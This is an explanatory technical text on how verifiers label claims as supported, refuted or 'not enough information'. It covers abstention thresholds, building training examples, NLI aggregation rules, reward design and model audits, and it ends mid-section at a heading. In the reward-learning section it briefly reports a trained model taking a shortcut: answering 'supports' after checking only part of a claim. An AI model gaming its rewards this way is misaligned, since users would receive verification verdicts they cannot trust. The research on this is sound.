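According to *LLMpedia*, a judge without this rule labels claims "refuted" when the evidence just doesn't mention them, which inflates the share of claims counted as false. The rule doesn't prevent every such error, so the software also looks for phrases such as "does not mention" in the judge's explanation of a "refuted" verdict, and changes the verdict to "insufficient" if it finds one. This changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

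If a verifier has to choose between "supports" and "refutes", it will mislabel every claim that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. Suppose a text contains 100 claims, of which the evidence supports 70, refutes 10 and leaves 20 open. With three labels, the false-claim rate, meaning the share of claims that the evidence refutes, is 10%. With the same evidence but only two labels, labeling the 20 open claims "refutes" would raise that rate to 30%, and labeling them "supports" would raise the share of supported claims from 70% to 90%.

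The results in *LLMpedia* show how much this can matter. GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, wrote an encyclopedia from memory. It started with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects linked there, and so on. The judge then compared claims from a sample of the articles with the Wikipedia pages on the same subjects.

| | Two links from the first article | Six links from the first article |
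|---|---|---|
| Articles checked | 184 | 102 |
| Supported | 84.6% | 56.0% |
| Refuted | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Insufficient evidence | 14.4% | 43.0% |

If the only labels were "supported" and "unsupported", the share of unsupported claims would rise from about 15% to 44%, and the model would seem to make far more mistakes on remote subjects. The third label shows that almost all of the unsupported claims are ones the Wikipedia page neither supports nor refutes.

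The labels don't establish *LLMpedia*'s conclusion that the model asserts no more falsehoods on remote subjects than on central ones. Wikipedia covers remote subjects less well, and a thin page is less likely to contain the sentence that would contradict a false claim. Some of the 43% could therefore be false. Others could be true and easy to confirm on a different page, because the judge was given only the page about the article's subject.

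In practice, NEI needs its own label because it calls for a different remedy than "refutes". If the evidence refutes a claim, someone should check that the source is reliable and then correct the text. If the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim, it makes sense to search again with different words or in different sources. The writer has to choose between removing the claim and marking it as unconfirmed only if that search also fails. In the example of 100 claims, a writer who deleted every unsupported claim would lose 30, of which as many as 20 could be true.

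### Verifiers with two labels

Many verifiers of generated text nevertheless use only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported". *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small verifier of the same name, has no separate label for contradiction because contradiction is rare in the benchmark it uses. It relabels both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "unsupported" in the NLI examples in its training data. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) use the same two labels for a newer verifier in *ThinknCheck* and agree that refutation is rare. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* counts annotators' "Cannot tell from evidence" answers as unsupported so that they can be compared with the verifiers' labels.

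There is a good argument for merging "refutes" and "not enough information" into one label when the text has to be based on a particular document. If a model summarises a meeting, everything in the summary should come from the transcript. A decision that the model invented is a fault whether the transcript contradicts it or doesn't mention it, even if the decision turns out to be real. Merging the two labels also spares annotators a choice they often disagree on. If the system will reject every unsupported sentence anyway, nobody needs to distinguish the two.

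Refuted claims are rare in some collections but not in others. In a random sample of *LLMpedia* articles that had a matching Wikipedia page, 1.2% of the claims were refuted and 30.5% were NEI. In the answers that Niwa and colleagues collected, 13.1% of the claims were refuted. Their questions were about misleading information, which probably produced more errors, and their annotators could use many websites instead of a single page. The share of refuted claims depends on the evidence as well as the text, because a verifier can only find contradictions in the sources it checks.

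Even if refuted claims are rare, they need attention most urgently. In the *LLMpedia* sample, a person looking for definite errors among the unsupported claims would have to read about 26 of them to find one that the evidence refutes. With three labels, that person could go straight to the refuted claims.

The "unsupported" label can also hide a misrepresentation of the source, as an example from *MiniCheck* shows. A guest in an interview accepts airlines' excuse that the weather caused their difficulties, but not their excuse about labour problems. A generated summary states that experts disagree with the airlines about both. The part about the weather misrepresents the guest, yet it gets the same label as a detail that the interview never mentions. Disagreement between sources can also be hidden, because *MiniCheck* counts a sentence as supported if at least one document supports it, even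 if another contradicts it.

Two labels are therefore enough when one document is the only permitted source and every unsupported claim will be handled the same way. For claims checked by open search, the third label is worth the extra difficulty, because the output of a two-label verifier doesn't show which unsupported claims the evidence refutes. Anyone who needs only two labels can merge "refutes" with NEI afterwards.

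### Abstaining as a decision

A verifier abstains when it outputs neither "supports" nor "refutes", either because the evidence doesn't settle the claim or because the model's confidence is low. In the first case, "not enough information" (NEI) is the correct label. In the second, the best choice depends on how harmful a mistake would be compared with leaving the claim undecided.

Suppose that a correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the verifier's most likely label has probability p of being correct, giving that label has an expected cost of 1 − p. The verifier should therefore give it only when

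1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c.

With c = 0.3, the model should answer only if p is at least 0.7. If a claim has probabilities of 0.6 for "supports", 0.3 for NEI and 0.1 for "refutes", answering "supports" has an expected loss of 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 for abstaining, so the model should abstain. If the probability of NEI is 0.9 instead, the model is confident and should answer NEI. A system with only three labels would return NEI in both cases, and a user would need to see the probabilities to tell them apart.

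Some mistakes may be worse than others. If the penalty for wrongly answering "supports" is 2, the condition for giving that label becomes 2(1 − p) ≤ c, and with c = 0.3 the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.85. Abdaljalil and colleagues assume that in science false support has a larger penalty than false refutation, and that abstaining has none. If abstaining really had no penalty, a verifier should answer only when it is certain. In practice it should have some penalty, because somebody else has to check the claim or do without an answer.

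The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. For example, about 70% of the labels to which a verifier assigns a probability of 0.7 must be correct.

Two measures describe how well a verifier abstains. Coverage is the share of claims for which it gives an answer, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage = answers given / all claims

selective risk = wrong answers / answers given

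If a verifier answers 80 of 100 claims and gets 8 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 10%. Neither figure means much alone, because a verifier could reach a selective risk of zero by answering only the easiest claim.

Abdaljalil and colleagues measured both for a system in which a language model first splits a claim into conditions and marks the critical ones. An NLI model then scores each condition against each sentence of the evidence. The label is "refutes" if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, "supports" if it supports all of them, and NEI otherwise. The system's confidence is the largest absolute difference between the supporting and contradicting scores for any critical condition. If the confidence is below a threshold, the system abstains by withholding the label, even if the label is NEI, so abstention is separate from NEI.

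They tested six language models on SciFact, which contains scientific claims and evidence from research abstracts, and PubMedQA, which contains biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. They conclude that abstaining substantially reduces errors and affects reliability more than the choice of language model does, but their figures support this only weakly.

On SciFact, the systems were wrong on about 60% of the claims at full coverage and about 50% at 80% coverage. When the researchers switched off the evidence check, the system answered "not enough information" (NEI) every time and was 100% accurate. When they forced it to answer "supports" or "refutes" every time, its accuracy was 0%. Both results are possible only if every reference label in the test was NEI. SciFact normally has all three labels, so something probably went wrong when the researchers loaded them. The test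 therefore can't show whether abstaining makes "supports" and "refutes" more reliable.

On PubMedQA, withholding the least confident answers at first slightly increased selective risk for all six models. With GPT-4o mini, for instance, it rose from 51.5% at full coverage to 54.2% at 90% coverage and 56.0% at 80%. The risk must fall at some lower coverage, because it averages 41.1% across all coverage levels, but by then the system leaves more than a fifth of the questions unanswered.

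Abstaining reduces risk only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. This system's confidence score may be a poor guide to correctness because it uses only the strongest condition. If the evidence clearly supports one critical condition and never mentions another, the confidence is still high. Abdaljalil and colleagues discuss using the weakest condition instead, which would at least lower the confidence in such cases.

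### How to build examples of missing evidence

Researchers need "not enough information" examples to train and test verifiers. They are harder to build than "supports" or "refutes" examples because annotators have no sentences to mark as evidence. Someone has to choose passages that don't settle the claim, and that choice affects what a verifier learns.

Thorne and colleagues tried two ways of supplying the missing evidence for NEI claims in FEVER. They used either a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia or a sentence from the page that best matched the claim. With the annotators' own evidence for the supported and refuted claims, the better of their two NLI models scored 88.0% when the NEI examples used random sentences and 80.8% when they used the closest page. In the full system, which searched for its evidence, training with sentences from the closest page did better, with an accuracy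 of 52.1% against 50.4% for random sentences. When the system also had to return correct evidence, the scores were 32.6% and 23.5%.

The random sentences were too easy as training examples of "not enough information" (NEI). A model can learn to answer NEI whenever a passage is about something else. This fails when a search returns passages that are on topic but don't settle the claim. The model trained on random sentences tended to label those passages "supports" or "refutes".

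Qiu and colleagues studied this problem on SciFact by training the same small language model several times, changing only the evidence in the NEI examples. They tested each version on 54 cases where human annotators had confirmed that the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient.

| Evidence in the NEI training examples | Share of the 54 cases labelled NEI |
|---|---|
| An empty placeholder | 0% |
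| An unrelated passage | 21.6% |
| A passage with similar wording that doesn't settle the claim | 69.1% |
| A sentence from the cited abstract that is not evidence for the claim | 67.9% |
| A mixture of five kinds | 91.5% |

The model trained on placeholders scored perfectly on other placeholders, but it had learned to detect an empty field. An ordinary test could therefore have overstated its ability to recognise missing evidence. For the model trained on unrelated passages, most errors were false "supports" labels, which suggests that it treated a shared topic as support.

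Larger models can learn the same behaviour. Before any special training, Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, labelled 96.3% of the 54 cases NEI. Part of that score came from overusing the label, since the model answered NEI for 45.3% of the wider test set, when only 34.5% of it was NEI. After training with placeholders, it labelled only 1.1% of the 54 cases NEI. Training with the mixture resulted in 85.6% and also made the model better at recognising refuted claims.

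Related passages make better examples, but they need checking. *Check-COVID* (2023), a dataset about news claims on COVID-19, pairs a claim with a sentence from the cited abstract that the annotator had not chosen as evidence. The sentence shares words and a topic with the claim, which makes the example difficult, but it could also support or refute the claim in a way the annotator missed. When Qiu and colleagues had people review 250 examples built from related passages, 10.8% were not clear cases of NEI.

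Another approach is to remove something from sufficient evidence. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) deleted whole sentences or optional parts of sentences, such as dates, numbers and adverbs, leaving the rest grammatical. One claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without "heavily" in the evidence, a reader still learns that he revised the screenplay but not how much.

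Deleting words from the evidence doesn't always make it insufficient, because the words may be irrelevant or the same fact may appear elsewhere. Atanasova and colleagues therefore asked three people whether the remaining evidence was sufficient in each case, and their answers agreed well (Fleiss kappa 0.81). They also gave the shortened evidence to three verifiers, all small by current standards, and selected 1,000 cases in which every verifier still labeled the claim as supported or refuted. People judged that necessary information was missing in 430 of these. In another 1,000 cases, all three verifiers changed their label to NEI, and people agreed with 972 of those changes. The verifiers detected missing dates most often, in 63% of cases, and missing adverbs least often, in 21%.

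Because the verifiers were reliable when they agreed on NEI, Atanasova and colleagues used them to produce new training examples without paying annotators. To train each verifier, they deleted part of the evidence and kept the result as an NEI example if the other two verifiers both answered NEI. Adding these examples raised the macro-F1 of one verifier, RoBERTa, from 59.1 to 69.6 on the shortened FEVER evidence. Its score on the ordinary FEVER test rose only from 88.7 to 89.2, which suggests that the earlier score had barely reflected the weakness.

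*MiniCheck* uses a similar method to create "unsupported" examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish the fact only when combined, then writes a document that includes all of these sentences. A new version of the document omits one of them, which usually leaves the claim unsupported, and GPT-4 checks that the remaining information doesn't still establish it. The verifier is therefore trained on the same claim with both sufficient and insufficient evidence, so it can't learn to predict the label from the claim alone.

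Creating "not enough information" (NEI) examples by deleting parts of sufficient evidence leaves out other insufficient evidence that a search returns, such as outdated pages and pages about the wrong person. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing NEI examples that resemble what a system's own search returns when it fails, and reporting the score for each kind of example separately.

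## How a verifier arrives at a label

A verifier can learn the three labels from examples like these or from rewards for correct answers, or it can follow written definitions of them. It can read the retrieved passages one at a time or all together, and the choice matters because many of them are irrelevant to the claim.

### Scoring passages one at a time

The oldest design still in wide use is the NLI classifier, a neural network trained on labelled pairs of texts such as the photo captions. The passage goes in as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and the network computes a score for each label. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If s, r and n are the scores for supports, refutes and NEI, then

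P(supports) = e^s / (e^s + e^r + e^n).

With s = 2.14, r = −0.69 and n = 0, the powers eˢ, eʳ and eⁿ are about 8.5, 0.5 and 1. They add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.85 for supports, 0.05 for refutes and 0.10 for not enough information.

The classifier scores each passage separately, and some rule then has to combine the results into one label. Suppose a search returns three passages with these probabilities:

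| | Supports | Refutes | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Passage 2 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Passage 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

The average gives NEI, and so does a majority vote, by two to one. Yet the second passage supports the claim, and the other two don't contradict it. They may be about something else. Averaging still counts them against the claim, and each additional irrelevant passage moves the result closer to NEI. The verifier in *Trust but Verify* (2026) combines passages by majority vote or weighted average, so it can make this mistake unless the weights favour the relevant passages. It also changes any label with confidence below 0.6 to NEI.

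The usual alternative is to compare the highest probabilities of "supports" and "refutes" across all the passages. Here those are 0.85 and 0.05, so the label is "supports". If neither reaches a threshold, the label is "not enough information".

*R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) uses these two maxima to choose between answers. A language model writes 16 candidate verdicts, each from its own sample of the retrieved passages. An NLI classifier scores the passages behind each candidate, with a threshold of 0.60 for both support and contradiction, and the results go into an overall score for the candidate. If that score or the system's estimated chance of being right is too low, the output is "uncertain". On FEVER, the system raised an eight-billion-parameter language model's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.7%, but only to 76.2% without the selection step. However, the published formula for the overall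 score rewards support and penalises contradiction whatever the candidate's verdict, so a clearly refuted claim would score far below the cut-off and come out as "uncertain". A system that never answered "refutes" could not have a macro-F1 above 67, and the paper reports 85.7, so the code presumably differs from the description.

When a verifier bases its label on the strongest passage, every extra passage is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the classifier wrongly finds strong support in 2% of irrelevant passages, and that these errors are independent. With eight irrelevant passages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%. With 40, it is about 55%. A verifier that uses this rule therefore benefits from having only a few well-chosen passages.

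### Reading passages together

Neither rule helps when no single passage is enough to judge the claim. To verify that Claire Danes is married to an English actor, a reader needs one sentence about her marriage and another about her husband. A classifier that processes each sentence separately should output NEI for both. The highest probability of "supports" might then be 0.05, and no calculation on the six probabilities, three per sentence, can show that the sentences together support the claim.

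Joining the passages into one premise could remedy this, but the classifier may not handle the longer premise well. According to *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), developers typically fine-tune NLI models on single-sentence premises, so there is no straightforward way to have them judge a growing set of sentences as a whole.

Reading passages together can also make a claim look supported when it isn't. For example, a verifier might check the invented claim "A fire destroyed the library in Marden in 2019" against two passages, one reporting that the library in Marden burned down in 1974 and the other reporting a fire at a warehouse in Marden in 2019. Together the passages cover every part of the claim, but neither reports a library fire in 2019. Dey and Collomosse (2026) call this patchwork aggregation in *The Warrant Gap*. A verifier that reads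 passages together has to check that they concern the same event, as well as that they cover the whole claim.

### Prompting a language model

A large language model can read all the passages at once and needs no special training to use the three labels. Its prompt has to do the work that training examples do for a classifier. This is a short example:

> Decide how the passages below bear on the claim. Use only these passages, even if you know more about the subject.
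>
> SUPPORTS: the passages together establish every part of the claim.
> REFUTES: the passages contradict at least one part of the claim.
> NOT ENOUGH INFORMATION: neither of these applies. A passage that does not mention something does not contradict it.
>
> You may do simple arithmetic. Combine passages only if they concern the same person, place or event.
> Write the label on the first line and the numbers of the passages you used on the second.
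>
> Claim: The school opened in 1920 with 40 pupils.
> Passage 1: Lessons at the school began in 1920.
> Passage 2: In its first year the school had two classes of twenty.

The answer should be "SUPPORTS" and "1, 2". Without permission to do arithmetic, a cautious model might answer NEI because no passage contains the number 40. Without the definitions, models would apply whatever standards of proof they had picked up in training, and those standards might differ.

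The restriction to the passages is harder to enforce, because a language model may have read about the subject during training, and a label based on memory looks the same as one based on the evidence. Asking the model to cite passage numbers at least gives a reader something to check. The fixed output format lets software find the label in the reply.

A prompt can also direct the model to details that it might otherwise miss. In the comparison at the end of this section, the prompt lists numbers, units, experimental conditions, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately" as details to watch for. For example, evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure by "up to 10%" doesn't support a claim that the drug lowers it by 10%.

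A verifier can choose the right label but cite a passage that doesn't justify it. Dey and Collomosse asked language models for a label and a quotation from the evidence, then used an NLI classifier to check whether the quotation entailed the claim. When Google's open model Gemma 2 9B had to decide only whether the evidence supported each of 1,000 FEVER claims, it was right 88.7% of the time. But the classifier found that the quotation entailed the claim for only 49.7% of the model's "supports" labels. The true share could be higher, because the classifier may have rejected some good quotations. It rarely accepted bad ones, with a precision of 0.98 when checked against evidence that people had marked.

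### Small models trained for verification

Large models are expensive to use for verification because even a short text can require many calls. In an example from *MiniCheck*, biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 facts each, so checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls per biography.

The paper uses a small model trained only for this task, the best version of which has 770 million parameters. For each document and claim, it outputs a score, usually from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 means "supported". With several documents, it applies the strongest-passage rule to whole documents, so it can combine sentences within a document but not across documents. It could not verify the claim about Acme's founder if each fact came from a different website.

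The training set has only 35,000 examples. About 21,000 come from an existing NLI dataset, chosen because earlier models had got them wrong. The other 14,000 are synthetic. Some use the documents described earlier, in which GPT-4 spread each fact over two sentences. For the rest, the researchers cut real documents into three parts each and had GPT-4 summarise each part in a sentence. They then deleted one sentence at a time from the document. After each deletion, GPT-4 judged which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported.

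The choice of training data made a large difference. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on the full NLI dataset, which has 163,000 examples and no synthetic ones. On ten test sets, mostly of text from language models, that version had a balanced accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 74.7% for MiniCheck and 75.3% for GPT-4. Running the 13,000 test cases cost $107 with GPT-4 and 24 cents with MiniCheck. A newer small verifier by Rao and colleagues, which writes out its reasoning first, scores slightly higher than a MiniCheck model with seven times as many parameters.

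### Learning from rewards

MiniCheck learns to judge the documents it is given. Reinforcement learning can also train a model to search for them, because the model attempts the whole task itself and a program scores its attempts. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained two three-billion-parameter language models this way.

The model starts by writing a plan and a search query. The search returns three short excerpts from a fixed collection of texts, and the model writes down what it concludes from them. It can then search again, up to three times in all, or give its answer, which consists of a label and a list of the excerpts that justify it. A program computes the reward as

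reward = label reward × validity weight + evidence reward + format reward.

- The label reward is 2 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one.
- The evidence reward compares the cited excerpts with those that annotators marked. It is the number of excerpts in both lists divided by the number in either, so it reaches 1 only if the lists are identical.
- The format reward is 1 if the output follows the required structure.
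- The validity weight applies to supported and refuted claims. It is 1 if the model cites all the marked evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half and 0 otherwise. For claims with the reference label NEI it is always 1.

Suppose a supported claim needs two excerpts. An attempt with the right label and both excerpts earns 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If the model finds only one excerpt, it doesn't have more than half the evidence, so the weight is 0 and the attempt earns 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, even with the right label. For each claim, the training algorithm compares several attempts and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

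These rules discourage guessing. When the search has not found the evidence, answering "supports" earns no label reward even if it is correct. Answering "not enough information" (NEI) earns a reward of 2 if that is the reference label, so it is the better answer whenever the evidence is missing.

He and colleagues report three kinds of accuracy, which distinguish getting the label right from getting both the label and the evidence right. The table shows them for one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, before and after training, on 900 FEVER claims split equally among the three labels. NEI claims need no evidence, so their accuracy is the same in every row.

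| | Supports | Refutes | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 71.0% → 78.3% | 67.0% → 75.3% | 50.3% → 55.0% |
| Right label and all the marked evidence | 48.3% → 58.0% | 43.0% → 54.7% | 50.3% → 55.0% |
| Right label and only the marked evidence | 5.0% → 45.7% | 1.7% → 46.7% | 50.3% → 55.0% |

(The paper prints the trained model's label accuracies for FEVER in the row of a larger model, and the reverse. The overall results show which figures belong to which.)

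The model mainly learned to cite precisely: averaged over the labels, the share of right labels rose from 62.8% to 69.6%, while the share with exactly the right evidence rose from 19.0% to 49.1%. The strictest measure fails a correct answer for citing one extra excerpt, and FEVER's annotators missed some good evidence. The middle row allows extra excerpts, but even there the trained model scores about 20 points below its label accuracy on supported and refuted claims. GPT-4o, a much larger model that He and colleagues didn't train, chose the right label more often (74.3%) but cited exactly the right evidence less often (41.1%).

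On the scientific claims in SciFact, nearly all of the gain in label accuracy came from NEI claims, where accuracy rose from 63.7% to 90.3%. It rose by 3 points on refuted claims and fell by 3 points on supported claims. One would expect this pattern from rewards that favour NEI when evidence is hard to find, although He and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

He and colleagues tested two of the rewards by removing them. Without the evidence reward, the model's citations improved for about 40 training steps and then got worse. Without the validity weight, the Qwen model cited all the necessary evidence less and less often after about 60 steps. They conclude that it had found a shortcut, such as answering "supports" after checking only one part of a claim. Fine-tuning the same model to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4o didn't work as a substitute for the rewards, because the share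 of FEVER claims with the right label and exactly the right evidence stayed at about 20%.

The evidence reward depends on annotators having marked the evidence in a fixed collection, which nobody has done for the open web. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to search the web and open pages, with up to 30 such actions per claim. An attempt receives a reward of 1 for the right label, up to 0.15 for reaching it with few actions, and 0.05 for correct formatting. Attempts with three actions or fewer get no efficiency bonus, because the bonus could otherwise reward stopping too early. The trained model averaged 70.4% accuracy on six datasets, the best result in the comparison.

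None of these rewards depends on whether the pages the model found justify its label, so a lucky guess gets the same reward for its label as a careful check. Wang and colleagues deal with evidence before reinforcement learning, when the model learns from example searches. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, reviewed each step after the first in those examples and sent back conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

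### Checking a claim part by part

Any of these verifiers can also check the parts of a claim separately. They usually combine the results using the rule described earlier for parts joined by "and". If any part is refuted, the whole claim is refuted. Otherwise, if any part is NEI, the whole claim is NEI.

*DecomposeRL* has an example with one refuted part and one open part. The claim is that both the Tantalus monkey and the vervet monkey live in Ethiopia and West Africa. The evidence lists countries where the Tantalus monkey lives, without Ethiopia, and contains nothing about the vervet. The model answers "I don't know" for the vervet, finds that Ethiopia is missing from the list for the Tantalus monkey, and labels the whole claim refuted. The unknown part doesn't matter once another part is false. (A strict reader might object that the evidence says the range "includes" these countries,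 which doesn't rule out others.)

The rule makes the final label sensitive to single errors. Take the claim about the school again, with evidence that establishes both the year and the number of pupils. If the verifier gets the year right, the final label depends entirely on how it judges the number:

| Opened in 1920 | Had 40 pupils | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | Supports | Supports |
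| Supports | NEI (error) | NEI |
| Supports | Refutes (error) | Refutes |

A verifier is more likely to mislabel a supported claim that has many parts, because it must recognise the support for every part. If it recognises each supported part 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will label a supported claim correctly 81% of the time when there are two parts and 59% of the time when there are five. An error on one part does not always change the label. If a claim gives a year and a number, and the verifier recognises that the evidence refutes the year, it will correctly label the whole claim as refuted even if it misjudges the number.

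A golf claim in *DecomposeRL* shows how one wrong answer can lead to a wrong verdict. The claim is that three of the five highest earners on the 2001 PGA Tour were from the United States. The evidence lists four Americans, but the model missed Davis Love III, counted three, and labeled the claim supported with 99.8% confidence. In its next answer, the model named all five players in order but didn't use that list to correct the count.

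The training in *DecomposeRL* rewards questions whose answers help determine the correct label. A second language model sees only the answers and applies the combination rule. If it can't recover the reference label, the questions have missed something important. The program also removes one answer at a time. A question scores highest if the correct label depends on its answer, and loses points if removing its answer turns a wrong label into a right one. The combination rule with three labels is used in this training step, but the finished verifier outputs only "supported" or "refuted".

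On nine datasets related to its training data, the trained model had an average balanced accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 83.7% for the same model with a plain prompt. Eight existing methods that split up claims, seven of them by prompting alone, all scored below the plain prompt on these datasets, at 81.9% or less. On two unrelated datasets, the trained model scored 69.8%, the best of the eight methods 67.0%, and the plain prompt 63.7%.

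Other tests confirm that splitting claims can lower accuracy. Dey and Collomosse had models check the who, what, when, where, why and how of a claim separately. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on FEVER fell from 88.7% to 61.1%, because a part such as "in 2019" means little without the rest of the sentence. Accuracy rose back to 78.7% when the model then checked the full claim against the passages it had found. *MiniCheck* reports a gain of only 0.3 points for GPT-4 and a loss of 1.4 points for its own best model, at two to four times the cost. It recommends against splitting claims for the verification step unless there is a clear benefit, although separate facts may still be easier to search for. Splitting also shows a reader which part of a claim failed, a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure.

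### One classifier and three language models on the same sentences

Comparisons between verifier designs are hard to interpret when each system searches for its own evidence. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) avoids this problem by giving every verifier the same five sentences for each claim. The study used 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, of which 858 were supported, 152 refuted and 1,025 NEI. The verifiers were an NLI classifier, which read the sentences one at a time, and three small open language models, which read them together. None had extra training for the datasets used. For each verifier, the table shows the share of claims it got right for each reference label, and its macro-F1.

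| | Supports | Refutes | NEI | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | 68% | 89% | 5% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 39% | 93% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 80% | 96% | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 27% | 80% | 0.64 |

The classifier found most of the refuted claims, but only 15% of its "refutes" answers were correct. It labelled 47 of the 1,025 NEI claims correctly. Most of these errors probably come from the rule for combining results across sentences rather than from a weakness in NLI classifiers.

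Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues left out the "not enough information" (NEI) probabilities so that irrelevant sentences wouldn't outweigh a relevant one. They added up the "supports" probabilities of the five sentences, weighted by relevance, did the same for "refutes", and divided each sum by the total of the two. A claim got the label whose share was at least 0.52. Because the shares add up to 1, the label could be NEI only if the share for "supports" was between 0.48 and 0.52. If each of the five sentences has a probability of 0.06 for "supports", 0.04 for "refutes" and 0.90 for NEI, all five are almost certainly irrelevant, but the share for "supports" is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.6, so the label is "supports". In 61.5% of the classifier's errors on NEI claims, it had assigned more than 90% of the weighted probability to NEI.

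The researchers had chosen this rule and threshold on 166 claims that were all supported or refuted, so any NEI answer counted as an error. A development set with some NEI claims would have exposed the problem. On the SciFact claims, none of which were labeled NEI, the classifier was right 74.3% of the time, about as often as the language models (70% to 78%).

The language models differed most on refuted claims. Llama answered NEI for 40% of them, while Mistral labelled 57 of the 152 as supported, a more harmful mistake. Qwen made that mistake only twice, but it answered NEI for a third of the supported claims. These differences may partly reflect the sources of the claims. All the refuted claims came from SciFact and all the NEI claims came from CliniFact, a clinical dataset, so a model that did worse on one kind of text would appear to do worse on a particular label.

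Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues combined the two designs in the hope that they would correct each other. The combined verifier answered "supports" or "refutes" only if the classifier and the language model agreed, and NEI otherwise. It did worse than the language model alone in all three cases. With Qwen, it corrected 11 wrong labels but overturned 133 right ones, because the classifier was usually wrong when the two disagreed. However, when Qwen and the classifier agreed, as they did for 31% of the claims, their label was right 91% of the time, compared with 81% for Qwen overall. A system could therefore keep Qwen's labels and use disagreement only to decide which claims a person should check.

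## Errors on "not enough information", in both directions

A verifier can wrongly answer "not enough information" (NEI) when the evidence settles the claim, or wrongly answer "supports" or "refutes" when the evidence leaves it open. The first error wastes evidence already found. The second is usually worse, because readers have little reason to recheck a claim that seems settled. Accuracy weights both errors equally, and making a verifier more cautious tends to reduce the second but increase the first. To measure them separately, researchers need to know what evidence the verifier had when it answered.

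### An audit that tracked the evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues designed their audit to record this. They used 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (which has claims written to make verifiers fail) and 100 from AVeriTeC. The three labels are about equally common across the two FEVER sets combined, but only seven of the AVeriTeC claims are labelled "not enough information". The judge, Qwen 3.5 9B (an open model with nine billion parameters), labelled every claim under two conditions. Both had a limit of eight passages per claim, but the collections searched were very different.

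| | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 46 annotated passages | 20.8 million passages from 5.4 million Wikipedia pages |
| FEVER 2.0 | 52 annotated passages | The same Wikipedia passages |
| AVeriTeC | The annotators' own questions and answers, one to ten per claim | 55 million passages from archived web pages, in a separate collection for each claim |

In the small stores, almost any search finds the annotated evidence. A single search gave the judge a complete set for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so nearly all remaining errors must arise after the search. In the full collections, the search itself can fail. The full Wikipedia collection still contains all the annotated sentences, but among millions of others. The AVeriTeC comparison is less controlled, because web pages replace the annotators' short answers, and for 60 of 99 claims at least one page the annotators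 cited is missing.

The researchers used all 293 claims while developing the system, so its accuracy on new claims could differ. They also compared search methods and let some versions search repeatedly, but the results below are for a single search unless stated otherwise.

### Answering NEI when the evidence is sufficient

With the small stores, the system answered NEI for 34 claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted. For 33 of them, the judge had all the annotated evidence, so a better search would not have helped. The judge chose NEI in 15 of these cases, apparently because it applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators. In the other 18, one of the software's fixed rules changed the judge's answer to NEI.

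AVeriTeC accounts for 23 of the 34 errors. The system answered NEI for 30 of the 100 AVeriTeC claims, and six of those had NEI as their reference label. It found six of the seven NEI claims, a recall of 86%, but its precision was 20%, which gives an F1 of 0.32. The system uses the label too often rather than rarely recognising missing evidence, a difference that F1 alone doesn't show.

To test whether other models do the same, the researchers gave ten judges identical packets from the small stores. Of the 293 claims, 215 had "supports" or "refutes" as their reference label. The table shows how many of these 215 ended as NEI, and how many of those a rule had changed.

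| Judge | Ended as NEI (of 215) | Changed by a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 17 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 28 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 37 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 40 | 8 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 43 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50 | 7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 60 | 5 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 75 | 21 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 82 | 3 |

The judges themselves chose NEI in 391 of the 476 cases. The NEI answers cluster on particular claims. No judge ended at NEI for 76 claims, while at least seven of the ten did for 26 claims. The judges may share a strict standard, but Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether these packets were complete, so some of the NEI answers may be right. Most of the packets probably were complete, since the small stores rarely failed to deliver the evidence in the main test.

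The smallest Qwen model gave the fewest unnecessary NEI answers in the ten-judge comparison, 17, but it gave 34 in the main test on the same claims. The ten-judge comparison used an earlier prompt and one fewer rule. The count therefore depends on the whole system, and changing the prompt or the rules can affect it as much as changing the model.

### Larger models that decided less often

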